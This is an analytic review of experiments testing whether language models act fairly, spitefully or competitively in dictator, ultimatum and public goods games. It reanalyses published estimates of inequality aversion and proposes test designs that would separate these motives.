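All of these except Maverick's are above 1, the limit that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people. Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than human subjects. They compare the models with human figures equivalent to 0.42 and 0.49. They place the 0.42 beside the models' dislike of being ahead, but it is close to the 0.426 that an earlier working paper by Nunnari and Pozzi gives for being behind. The working paper's figure for being ahead is 0.290, which makes the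 gap between models and people look larger.

The size of the gap is also doubtful because many combinations of alpha, beta and noise fit the models' offers equally well. The offers provide only two rates, how quickly they become rarer below half and how quickly they become rarer above it. By the printed equations, the first rate depends on (2 × beta − 1)/noise and the second on (1 + 2 × alpha)/noise, which leaves three unknowns to estimate from two rates.

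For OLMo 2, a beta of 3.7 with an alpha of 1.1 and noise of 0.37 predicts the same offers as a beta of 1.5 with an alpha of 0 and noise of 0.12. Setting alpha to 0 for the other seven models that tended to share gives betas between 0.70 and 0.90. The data can show that beta is above 0.5 for these models, which an even split already implies, but not that it is three or ten times the human average. They also can't show that the noise is small, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign that the formula describes the models well.

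Estimating beta as a logarithm also forces it to be positive, so the estimate cannot be zero, which would mean indifference to leads, or negative, which would mean a taste for them. Gemma 3's offers of zero are consistent with either, as well as with a slight dislike of leads.

### What the models wrote about their offers

When the prompt asked for a reason, many answers referred to fairness or to published research on bargaining. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Such offers make sense in the ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the offer is rejected. In this game, Phi 4 would have kept the whole pot after a rejection, so its generosity may partly be a strategy carried over from the ultimatum game.

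Gemma 3 made the same mistake in the other direction. It wrote that it wanted to maximise its payout and was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". This explanation points towards self-interest, as it gave no sign of wanting to finish ahead of the other player. When the researchers pressed Phi 4 about its choice, it defended the offer as closer to how humans behave. A model that answers this way is describing what people do rather than choosing what it prefers.

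Cook and colleagues conclude that the newer models know at least some of the relevant economics and draw on it when a prompt resembles a famous experiment. They do not count how often this happened or try to separate it from the models' preferences. In another part of the study, which asked when to accept a job offer, many models immediately recognised the textbook problem behind the question.

### Changing the story, the character and the activations

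The researchers tried three ways of changing the offers. The first, which they call prompt masking, tells a different story with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount of p on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price, so the trader's best discount is zero. In others, a traveller back from Japan sells leftover yen to a friend, or a landlord considers cutting a tenant's rent.

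The models often offered less in the new stories. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions. In two landlord versions, OLMo 2's average fell from about half to 22% and 6%, and Phi 4's to 16% and 6%. But Phi 4 still suggested a yen discount of about 53%, and Gemma 3, which had given nothing in the plain game, offered 13% and 12% in the landlord versions.

Cook and colleagues suggest that masking works partly by drawing models away from the academic literature, and that offers fall as the people in the story become more distant from each other. Their data give little support to the idea about distance. When they replaced the acquaintance buying the yen with a best friend, no model's average changed by more than about two percentage points.

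The stories also change what a sensible answer looks like. Landlords do sometimes reduce rents, though rarely by half, and one version asks the model to predict a landlord's offer, not to make a choice about its own payoff. Many of the masked prompts also ask for advice. In the plain game, asking for advice was enough to bring both Llama 4 models and both Mistral Small models close to zero, but not OLMo 2 or Phi 4, so the story itself probably mattered for them.

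The second method was to assign personas. The researchers drew 60 fictional Americans from a dataset published by Nvidia, each with an age, a job, a place of residence and a character sketch, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but 1% to 6% of the variation in the other models' offers. Gemma 3 gave more with a persona than without one, and its average offer differed by 18.5 percentage points depending on whether the persona appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message.

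For the other models, a persona mostly changed how they explained their offers. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and justified it as a practical approach in keeping with her professional values. Since the reasons changed with the persona while the offers stayed much the same, there is little ground for treating any one of those reasons as the cause. These personas were demographic sketches, and direct instructions to compete may well have a stronger effect.

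The third method, control vectors, changes the model's internal state and leaves the prompt alone. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They used the differences between the activations for each pair to find a direction that separates self-interest from fairness. While the model answers a new question, they can add a positive multiple of this direction to its activations to push it towards self-interest, or a negative multiple to push it towards fairness.

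The researchers built the vectors only from the currency-trading story, where most models already offered close to nothing and the vectors had only slight effects. The same vectors had much larger effects in the plain dictator game. Stronger positive settings moved offers from Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 2 from near half towards zero, and extreme negative settings brought even Gemma 3 towards an even split. They plot about 100 answers per setting and do not report average changes.

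This is good evidence that what a model has learned about fairness affects its offers, beyond the wording of the prompt. It is weak evidence about positional preferences, because the prompts contrasted fairness with self-interest and none described an agent that wants to beat the other player. Even a vector for competitiveness would be hard to test in this game, because a dictator that already offers nothing cannot increase its lead.

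### A test that separates the motives

*The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) introduces the Equality Equivalence Test, which avoids this problem. The player repeatedly chooses between an equal allocation and an unequal one. The unequal option puts the player ahead in one set of questions and behind in the other. Within each set, the other person's payoff from the unequal option stays fixed while the player's own rises from question to question, and the researcher records where the player switches to the unequal option.

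Suppose the equal allocation is always (10, 10), and the unequal option is (m, 7) in one set and (m, 13) in the other. The table shows how large m must be before each kind of player takes the unequal option, and what that player would do as a dictator.

| Player | As dictator | Takes (m, 7) above | Takes (m, 13) above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Keeps everything | 10 | 10 |
| Inequality aversion, alpha 0.5, beta 0.3 | Keeps everything | 11.3 | 11 |
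| Spite, lambda 0.5 | Keeps everything | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Rank bonus, s = 1.5 | Keeps everything | 8.5 | 10 |
| Inequality aversion, alpha 1, beta 0.6 | Splits evenly | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| Equal weight on both payoffs | Indifferent | 13 | 7 |

Four players who make the same choices in the dictator game now choose differently. Choosing (9, 7) over (10, 10) is the clearest sign of a positional preference. The player gives up a point to get ahead when it could have had equality, so inequality aversion can't explain the choice. The (m, 13) questions then separate spite from a desire for rank, because a spiteful player needs extra payment to accept the other player's gain and a player with a rank bonus does not.

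Kerschbamer's test does not assume a particular utility function. Its two switching points measure whether a player's concern for the other is positive or negative, and how strong it is, both when ahead and when behind.

Abels and colleagues gave this test to their three models as one of 15 sets of choice questions. They pooled the answers to estimate one set of preferences for each model, and their main text gives no separate result for the test. I found no study that reports a language model's results on this test alone. Such results would be useful because their formula does not separate leads from deficits, while the switching points from the (m, 7) questions would show directly whether any of the three models gives up earnings to be ahead.

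The last row of the table gives the pooled result, with roughly equal weight on both payoffs and almost none on the gap between them. This corresponds to a Fehr-Schmidt beta of 0.5 and alpha of −0.5. A player with these values maximizes the total payoff and is indifferent to how a fixed pot is divided.

### Equality against a larger total

Because every division of a fixed pot adds up to the same total, dividing one can't reveal a conflict between equality and efficiency. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, studied cases in which the two conflict. Their four main models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and are now outdated, but the experiment shows how much the form of a question can affect the answers.

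The models divided objects among other people rather than playing for themselves. The people valued the objects differently, and the problems were ones that Herreiner and Puppe had given to human subjects in 2007. In one of the paper's examples, the first person values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving the third object to the first person and the first object to the second leaves both with 35, but the second object goes unused. Giving the first and third objects to the first person and the second object to the second makes both better off, with values of 80 and 40, but creates a gap of 40 between them.

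When asked for the fairest division, the human subjects often minimised the gap. The models rarely did, unless the equal division was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. When the prompt did not ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise the total.

When Hosseini and Khanna offered a list of possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. Finding an equal division of several objects requires searching through many combinations, but recognising one on a list is easy. An even split is also easy to find in the dictator game, so a model may offer half there and tolerate large gaps in a harder problem even if its values are the same in both.

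All four models also changed their answers when the prompt made them one of the people receiving objects, while the human subjects showed no statistically significant change. Having a stake, even an imaginary one, seems to have affected the models' answers.

### A preference for equality or a habit of sounding fair?

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and raters tend to like answers that seem considerate. Cook and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when its answers seemed likely to be judged. Training on these ratings might also lead a model to offer half.

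If the models were simply trying to please the user, we would expect their most generous offers to go to the user. Llama 4 Maverick fits this, with 20% for the user and 2% for an abstract Player B. The two Mistral Small models do the reverse, giving the user 16% and 29% and Player B 44% and 51%. A desire to please may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it.

A learned association between questions about dividing money and the answer "half" fits more of the evidence. It would explain why Phi 4 and OLMo 2 recommended an even split to someone who only wanted points, and why Phi 4 defended its offer with a rule from another game. The effects of masking also fit this explanation, but they fit a real preference equally well. People also tend to give less to strangers than to those they know, and nobody would expect a currency trader to split a position equally with an institutional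 buyer.

Varying how many points the recipient gets for each point given would help to settle the matter. If the experimenter triples every gift, the dictator loses 1 point for every 3 the recipient gains, and a dictator that is ahead gains from giving whenever beta is above 0.25. If the experimenter instead cuts each gift to a third, the threshold rises to 0.75. Testing a few such rates would put both an upper and a lower bound on beta, which a single rate cannot do.

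Tripling the gifts would also help show whether a model dislikes inequality or has merely learned to answer "half". With a pot of 100, a player that dislikes inequality gives 25, which leaves both players with 75. A model that has learned to answer "half" gives 50 and keeps 50, while the recipient gets 150. Some of the question sets that Abels and colleagues used do vary the price of giving, and the near-zero weight on the gap between payoffs makes a strong dislike of inequality look unlikely, at least in those 2026 models.

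## When a model refuses a low offer, is it being fair or spiteful?

The dictator game reveals almost nothing about alpha, the dislike of being behind. The ultimatum game reveals more because the player receiving the offer makes the final decision. A proposer suggests how to divide a pot, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the proposer offers 20 points out of 100. If the responder refuses, it loses 20 points and the proposer loses 80. A responder that cares only about its own payoff accepts, because 20 is more than 0. An inequality-averse responder with an alpha of 1 values the offer at 20 − 60 = −40 and a refusal at 0, so it refuses. A spiteful responder with a lambda of 0.5 values the offer at 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −20 and also refuses. All three would accept an offer of 40.

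### Why refusals cannot separate the motives

Let s be the share of the pot on offer, from 0 to 1. As long as s is below one half, an inequality-averse responder accepts when

s − alpha × (1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ alpha/(1 + 2 × alpha)

A spiteful responder accepts when

s − lambda × (1 − s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ lambda/(1 + lambda)

With an alpha of 1, the smallest acceptable share is one third. As alpha grows, this share approaches one half but never reaches it. A difference maximiser, with a lambda of 1, refuses any offer below one half.

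The two thresholds are equivalent. A spiteful player has an alpha of lambda/(1 − lambda), and substituting this into the first threshold gives lambda/(1 − lambda + 2 × lambda), which simplifies to the second, lambda/(1 + lambda). For example, a player with an alpha of 1 and a player with a lambda of 0.5 both refuse offers below one third. Low offers never put the responder ahead of the proposer, so refusing them doesn't show whether the responder is fair or spiteful.

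Some competitive players accept any positive offer. A player with a rank bonus does so because refusing leads to a tie at zero, which earns no bonus. A player that enjoys being ahead (a negative beta) but does not mind being behind (an alpha of 0) does so too. A model that accepts one point out of 100 may therefore be indifferent to its rival's score, or it may be competitive but unable to win.

### Spiteful refusals in people

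*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises literature showing that people often refuse offers below 20% of the pot. A threshold of 20% corresponds to an alpha of one third or a lambda of one quarter. Many economists took these refusals as a sign of fairness, with people giving up money to punish a greedy proposer. If fairness alone explained the refusals, the people who refuse low offers should also be the ones who share when they are dictators.

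The evidence on whether people refuse low offers out of fairness or spite is mixed. Kirchsteiger (1994) proposed that envy could explain refusals even if people had no taste for fairness. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) found no correlation between refusing unfair offers and behaving generously in other games, and suggested that people refuse to avoid accepting an inferior status. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014) found two kinds of people who refuse often, one prosocial and one spiteful.

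*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) adds a moral term to the Fehr-Schmidt formula. The term rewards a player for doing what would work out well if the other player did the same. If you demand 40 but offer 30, you would earn nothing against a copy of yourself, so the term discourages demanding more than you offer. In this model, a player refuses some positive offers if and only if it is at all spiteful. When spite is low, a stronger moral concern raises both the player's offers and the lowest offer it will accept.

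They use "spite" more broadly than usual. In their setting, according to a footnote, it is equivalent to disliking being behind, so the result does not show that people who refuse want to be ahead. Their estimates from an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger are more informative. Two of the three types of people refuse low offers. One of these gives a substantial share as dictator, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to beat the other player. The other gives nothing, which fits either spite or an ordinary dislike of being behind combined with a beta below 0.5.

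### Two controls

One control has a computer draw the division at random while a person still collects the proposer's share. The payoffs are the same as before, so both formulas predict the same refusals. If a responder accepts an offer from the computer that it would refuse from a person, it must have been reacting to the person's conduct. If the computer is itself the proposer, the responder may not see itself as behind anyone. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that people care less about fairness when they deal with machines.

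The other control is the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps its share. Refusing an offer of 20 out of 100 changes the outcome from (20, 80) to (0, 80). The inequality-averse responder above values these outcomes at −40 and −80, and the spiteful one at −20 and −40, so both accept. A responder who refuses must have another reason, such as pride or protest. In a language model, it could be a learned habit of answering "refuse" whenever an offer looks unfair.

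### Six models as responders

The most detailed study of language models in the ultimatum game is Araujo and Uhlig's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026). They tested six models, the oldest from 2023 and the newest, GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. The pot was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI model. They collected at least 50 answers for most combinations, each in a fresh context, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers.

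As responder, each model stated the lowest share it would accept instead of accepting or rejecting specific offers, so the study has no rejection rates. The table shows the average answer across all pots and pairings, the alpha or lambda that would produce it, and the average share the same model offered as proposer.

| Model | Lowest share accepted | Implied alpha | Implied lambda | Share offered as proposer |
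|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 16.5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 1.3 | 0.57 | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 | 0.88 | 62.3% |

GPT-5 mini behaves as a pure payoff maximiser would. Its threshold stayed close to zero for every pot and every kind of opponent.

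Hatred of being behind probably doesn't explain the two highest thresholds, because both models offered more than 60% of the pot as proposers. That put them behind by choice, which a player with an alpha of 7 would never do. These are the two smallest models in the study, and they may tend to answer "half or more" to questions about dividing money. When Llama 3.2 played for itself against a person, it demanded even more, about 69% of a $10 pot in the researchers' regression. Neither inequality aversion nor a lambda of 1 or less can produce a threshold above one half.

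The three models in the middle fit a mild dislike of being behind, but their thresholds changed with the size of the pot, whereas both formulas imply that a player demands the same share of any pot. DeepSeek's threshold fell from about 24% of $10 to 4% of $10,000, and Gemma's fell from about 20% to 3%. Human responders also refused low offers less often as the stakes rose when Andersen and colleagues ran the game in north-east India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, as Polachek and colleagues recount. The models may have learned this pattern from human behaviour, or they may treat a refusal as a gesture worth making only when it costs little money.

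The opponent mattered too. Gemma asked for about 35% of $10 when it advised a person facing another person, and for between 11% and 19% in the other pairings, which suggests it was partly describing how people bargain. Llama 3.3 produced the only result that looks like rivalry with another model. When it played for itself against an AI, its threshold rose from about 2% of $10 to about half of $10,000, which is where a difference maximiser would set it. When a person was involved on either side, the threshold fell towards zero as the pot grew. Yet as a proposer, the same model offered another AI about 92% of a $10 pot and even more of larger ones, which a model that wanted to beat other models would not do.

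GPT-5 mini's near-zero threshold also conflicts with its behaviour in the points game that Ramamoorthy and colleagues ran, where it gave up a point because the best-paying option would leave it "worse off comparatively". If spite drove that choice, its lambda was above 0.2 and it should refuse any offer below one sixth of the pot. If inequality aversion drove it, its alpha was above 0.5 and it should refuse anything below a quarter. A rank bonus would explain both results, since a player with one gives up points if that puts it ahead, but accepts any offer when it can't get ahead. But the prompts in the points game mentioned scores and evaluations, while Araujo and Uhlig kept theirs deliberately plain, and that difference alone could explain the conflict.

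### Three kinds of behaviour

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In "Spock Mode", named after the *Star Trek* character, a model maximises its payoff by offering little and accepting almost anything. In "Human Mode", it offers a fair share and refuses low offers. In "Altruistic Mode", it gives away more than half. The same model can show all three patterns as the pot and the players change. As responders, the models mostly leaned towards Spock Mode.

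They also considered a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy answers from published experiments, and concluded from the models' written reasons that it played little or no role. Other evidence suggests that published experiments do have some influence. Polachek and colleagues print reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1, deciding what to offer, wrote "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally" and then recalled that proposers usually offer 30% to 40%. Cook and colleagues found similar recall in the dictator game.

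### What the proposers gave up

A proposer that cares only about money should offer the lowest share that the responder will accept. Araujo and Uhlig measured what percentage of its possible payoff each model gave up by offering more or less than this. They assumed that people accept 25% or more, and that an AI responder has the same threshold as the model making the offer. A proposer that offers a person half the pot gets 50% when it could have had 75%, so it gives up a third of its possible payoff. One that offers a person 20% gets nothing, so it gives up all of it. The table shows the average percentage for each model. A dash means the paper gives no estimate.

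| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising, against an AI | Advising, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 28 | – | 100 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65 | 80 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 60 | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47 | 77 | 56 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 97 | 50 | 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 65 | 45 | 58 |

A high loss can come from offering too much or too little. Llama 3.3 lost almost everything against other AIs because it gave almost everything away. GPT-5 mini lost almost everything when it advised a person facing another person, because it suggested offering about 3%, which the researchers assumed the other person would refuse. Its 96% loss against an AI can only come from offers so close to zero that they fell below a threshold of a fraction of a percent. The measure counts these near misses as total losses.

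Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models do not try to maximise the proposer's payoff, and suspect that training them to be helpful and polite is part of the cause. In explaining their offers, many models treated a refusal as the main danger and gave up more of the pot to avoid it. When advising a person who faced an AI, Mistral suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9. Other models described the game as zero-sum or cited tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although this game was played only once. Such offers are poor evidence of kindness, but they count against a desire to finish ahead, since a spiteful proposer, like one maximising their own payoff, would offer as little as the responder would accept.

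Some models may not have considered that the other player could refuse. Polachek and colleagues had ten models play proposer in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, and told them that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer the minimum. Only five of the ten, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more when the other player could refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four older models offered less. None of the models played responder, so the study cannot show which offers they would refuse.

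### Do models accept less than people?

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models for the smallest amount they would accept from a pot of $100 and compared the answers with human data. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B would accept less than people did, but DeepSeek V3 would not. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs, as a payoff maximiser would.

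Adding a persona changed the responder's answers more often than it changed answers in any other game the researchers ran. About 52% of the comparisons between a persona and no persona were statistically significant, against 12.5% in a game about contributing to a common project. Replacing the open question with a list of amounts also changed many answers. Some of these changes may come from the list itself, which went up from zero in steps of $5, so GPT-4o could not have repeated its answer of $1.

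*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports an alpha of 0.454 and a beta of 0.542 for Google's Gemma-7B, estimated in November 2025. The paper concludes that the model reverses the human pattern because it is more averse to being ahead than to being behind, but neither number supports that conclusion well.

An alpha of 0.454 implies that the model refuses offers below about 24%, yet the paper also says that it accepts any positive offer. The likely explanation is the size of the pots, which ran from $2 to $10 with offers in whole dollars. The smallest positive offer was therefore between 10% and 50% of the pot. The researchers do not print their exact calculation, but they follow earlier work by Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, which estimates alpha as

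alpha = t / (pot − 2t)

where t is the smallest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. A purely selfish responder that refuses $0 and accepts $1 from every pot between $3 and $10 would get an average alpha of 0.34 from this formula. With a pot of $2, the formula divides by zero. The estimate for Gemma-7B is therefore only slightly higher than that of a player with no dislike of being behind.

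The formula for beta is worse, because it does not measure a dislike of being ahead. As Ross and colleagues print it, beta is 1 minus the average share the model offers. A model that offers nothing would get a beta of 1, the highest possible guilt, and one that gives everything away would get 0. Gemma-7B's beta of 0.542 is what this formula gives for an average offer of 45.8%, close to the 46% to 48% that the model offered when the researchers varied the players' gender.

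Ross and colleagues studied models that are now outdated, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They concluded that models have less envy and more guilt than people. The envy result is better supported, because it rests on what the models accepted when the researchers made them real offers. Their figure for guilt has the fault just described. Their formula rates GPT-4, which offered 46%, as guiltier than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered 62%.

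Before analysing a model's answers, they checked that it could work out each player's payoff, and dropped the models that failed. Llama 2 13B passed this check but then refused every offer, which fits neither formula and suggests that a model can do the arithmetic without understanding the game.

Newer models that reason before answering may accept low offers more readily. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that such models choose between gambles and sure payments much as someone maximising expected gains would. But models primed with even mild fear never chose to gamble, so a prompt with an emotional tone might change refusals too. GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, is the newest model in any of these responder experiments, so the low thresholds may or may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

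### Which controls have models faced?

Araujo and Uhlig's comparison of human and AI proposers comes closest to the computer-offer control, but their AI proposer chose its offer and kept its share, so the prompt removed neither the intention behind the offer nor the gap in payoffs. Four of the six models set different thresholds for AI and human proposers. DeepSeek and Llama 3.2 set higher thresholds for people, while Gemma and Llama 3.3 set lower ones. Drawing the offer at random, with another player still collecting the rest, would show whether a model reacts to the proposer's conduct or to the payoffs.

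One study has tested language models on the impunity game. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) had people and a language model write everyday scenarios structured like various games, then gave them to GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, an older question-answering model. They chose the impunity version because they found it very hard to write a believable story in which a refusal also makes the proposer lose its share. They didn't run the standard version, so their results cannot show whether a model refuses in order to hurt the proposer. A search in October 2026 found no impunity test of a newer model. Most studies ask only for a minimum acceptable offer, as Li and Shirado (2025) did in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

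A small change to the rules would separate the motives. Suppose the proposer offers an even split of 100 points, and a refusal leaves the responder with 45 and the proposer with nothing. By refusing, the responder gives up 5 points and takes 50 from the proposer. A self-interested responder accepts, and so does an inequality-averse one, because refusing would lower its payoff and create a gap between the players. Fairness therefore could not explain a refusal, but spite could if the responder's lambda is above 0.1, and a rank bonus could if being ahead is worth more than 5 points to the responder.

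## In public goods games, do models hold back or punish to come out ahead?

The dictator and ultimatum games involve one rival, while a public goods game is played in a group. Every player receives the same number of tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the project and divides the result equally among all the players, including any who gave nothing, so anyone can get ahead by giving less than the others.

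### What a kept token buys

Let m be the amount that each player gets back from one token in the project. If the experimenter doubles the tokens and splits them four ways, m is 2/4, or 0.5. A player that starts with 10 tokens and contributes c of them earns

x = 10 − c + m × (all tokens in the project)

Contributing a token changes the giver's payoff by m − 1 and everyone else's by m, so the giver loses one point relative to every other player, whatever the value of m. Because everyone receives the same amount from the project, one player finishes ahead of another by the number of extra tokens it kept.

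When m is below 1, as in the usual design, keeping a token raises a player's own payoff by 1 − m and its lead over the others by 1. A player that wants to earn as much as possible and a player that wants to beat the others both keep everything, so holding back does not show which motive a player has. When m is above 1, the motives conflict, because keeping a token still increases the player's lead but lowers its payoff.

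If four players have 10 tokens each, m is 1.5, and all of them give everything, each earns 40 × 1.5 = 60 points. If one player gives nothing instead, it earns 10 + 30 × 1.5 = 55 and the others earn 45 each, so it gives up 5 points to lead by 10 instead of tying.

The table shows how many of its 10 tokens each kind of player gives. For the spiteful player, the rival's payoff is the average payoff of the other three.

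| Player | m = 0.5, others give everything | m = 1.5, others give everything | m = 1.5, others give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Inequality aversion, alpha 1, beta 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Spite, lambda 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank bonus, s = 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The player with the rank bonus keeps a single token, which lowers its payoff by half a point but puts it one point ahead. The last column shows that a player may hold back at an m above 1 without trying to get ahead. A player that hates being behind also keeps its tokens if it expects the others to keep theirs, and at an m of 1.5 any alpha above 0.5 is enough. The clearest test of whether a player wants the lead is therefore one where it knows that the others are giving everything.

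Varying m would also measure how spiteful a player is. A spiteful player gives only when m is above 1/(1 − lambda), which is 2 for a lambda of 0.5, while a difference maximiser gives nothing at any m.

### People hold back even when giving pays

Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, had people play two forms of a public goods game. A subject earned the most by giving everything in the first form and by giving nothing in the second. Subjects fell short of full contribution in the first by at least as much as they exceeded zero in the second. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that these subjects cared first about their ranking in the group and only then about their total payoff.

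Confusion could explain part of this result. Subjects who chose at random would give about half in both versions, missing the best strategy by the same distance. Only a larger shortfall when giving earns more suggests something beyond confusion, and even then some subjects may have kept their tokens because they expected others to keep theirs.

Other experiments also suggest that the effect is not universal. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007) repeated the design in China and found that Chinese subjects chose significantly differently from Japanese ones. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, randomly assigned each player's private value for a token and changed it after every decision. They found only sparse evidence of spite, and more free-riding (keeping one's tokens while others pay for the project) than earlier experiments had.

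The experiments with language models below do not repeat this test. In a full group, their standard settings put m between 0.23 and 0.5, so a model earns more and improves its standing with every token it keeps. The test would need only a small change to their prompts, but a model that gives nothing at an m of 1.5 might be repeating the textbook answer that giving nothing is rational, which it may have seen many times in training. Asking it to calculate its payoff from each option first would help to show whether it knew that holding back would lower its earnings.

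### Models that reason give less

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared four ordinary models with four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. All eight date from 2024 or early 2025. In the public goods game, each of four players had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. The project doubled the contributions, so m was 0.5, and a player who contributed lost 50 points and gave each of the others 50. They asked each model 100 times. The table also shows how much of 100 points each model gave away as a dictator.

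| Model | Contributed in the public goods game | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 93% | 32% |

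In each pair, the reasoning model contributed less. The difference ranged from 6 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 98 for Google's. DeepSeek V3 mostly kept its points without any special reasoning.

Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again cut its contributions by 57.7%. Differences in training cannot explain these drops, because the model was the same throughout.

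They then had groups of four play ten rounds, with every mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, against 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures appear to be the whole group's gain beyond the points it was given, and the maximum gain was 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less often, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, so the gap between them narrowed. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started out contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%.

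The rise in o1's contributions is evidence against rivalry. With an m of 0.5, a difference maximiser never contributes. A player that cares only about its own payoff contributes only if it expects to persuade the others to give. An inequality-averse player with a beta above 0.5 contributes when the others do, because keeping its points would put it too far ahead.

### Choosing whether anyone can punish

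In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of a round, each agent joined one of two groups. Every agent received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. A token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and a token spent on a punishment took 3 away. Members of the other group could not reward or punish anyone.

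The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the group's members, so m was 0.23 if all seven agents joined the same group. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if no one contributed. The researchers ran the experiment between January and March 2025, five times for most models and once each for o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

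| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding choices | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
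| o3-mini, low (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model. But o3-mini on its medium setting gave 10 tokens in nearly every round and almost never as little as 5. It explained that this matched what the others were doing, so its behavior was closer to conformity than greed.

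On its high setting, o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if every agent had given nothing. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, one from the punisher and three from its target, so a group that punishes often can earn less than one that never cooperates.

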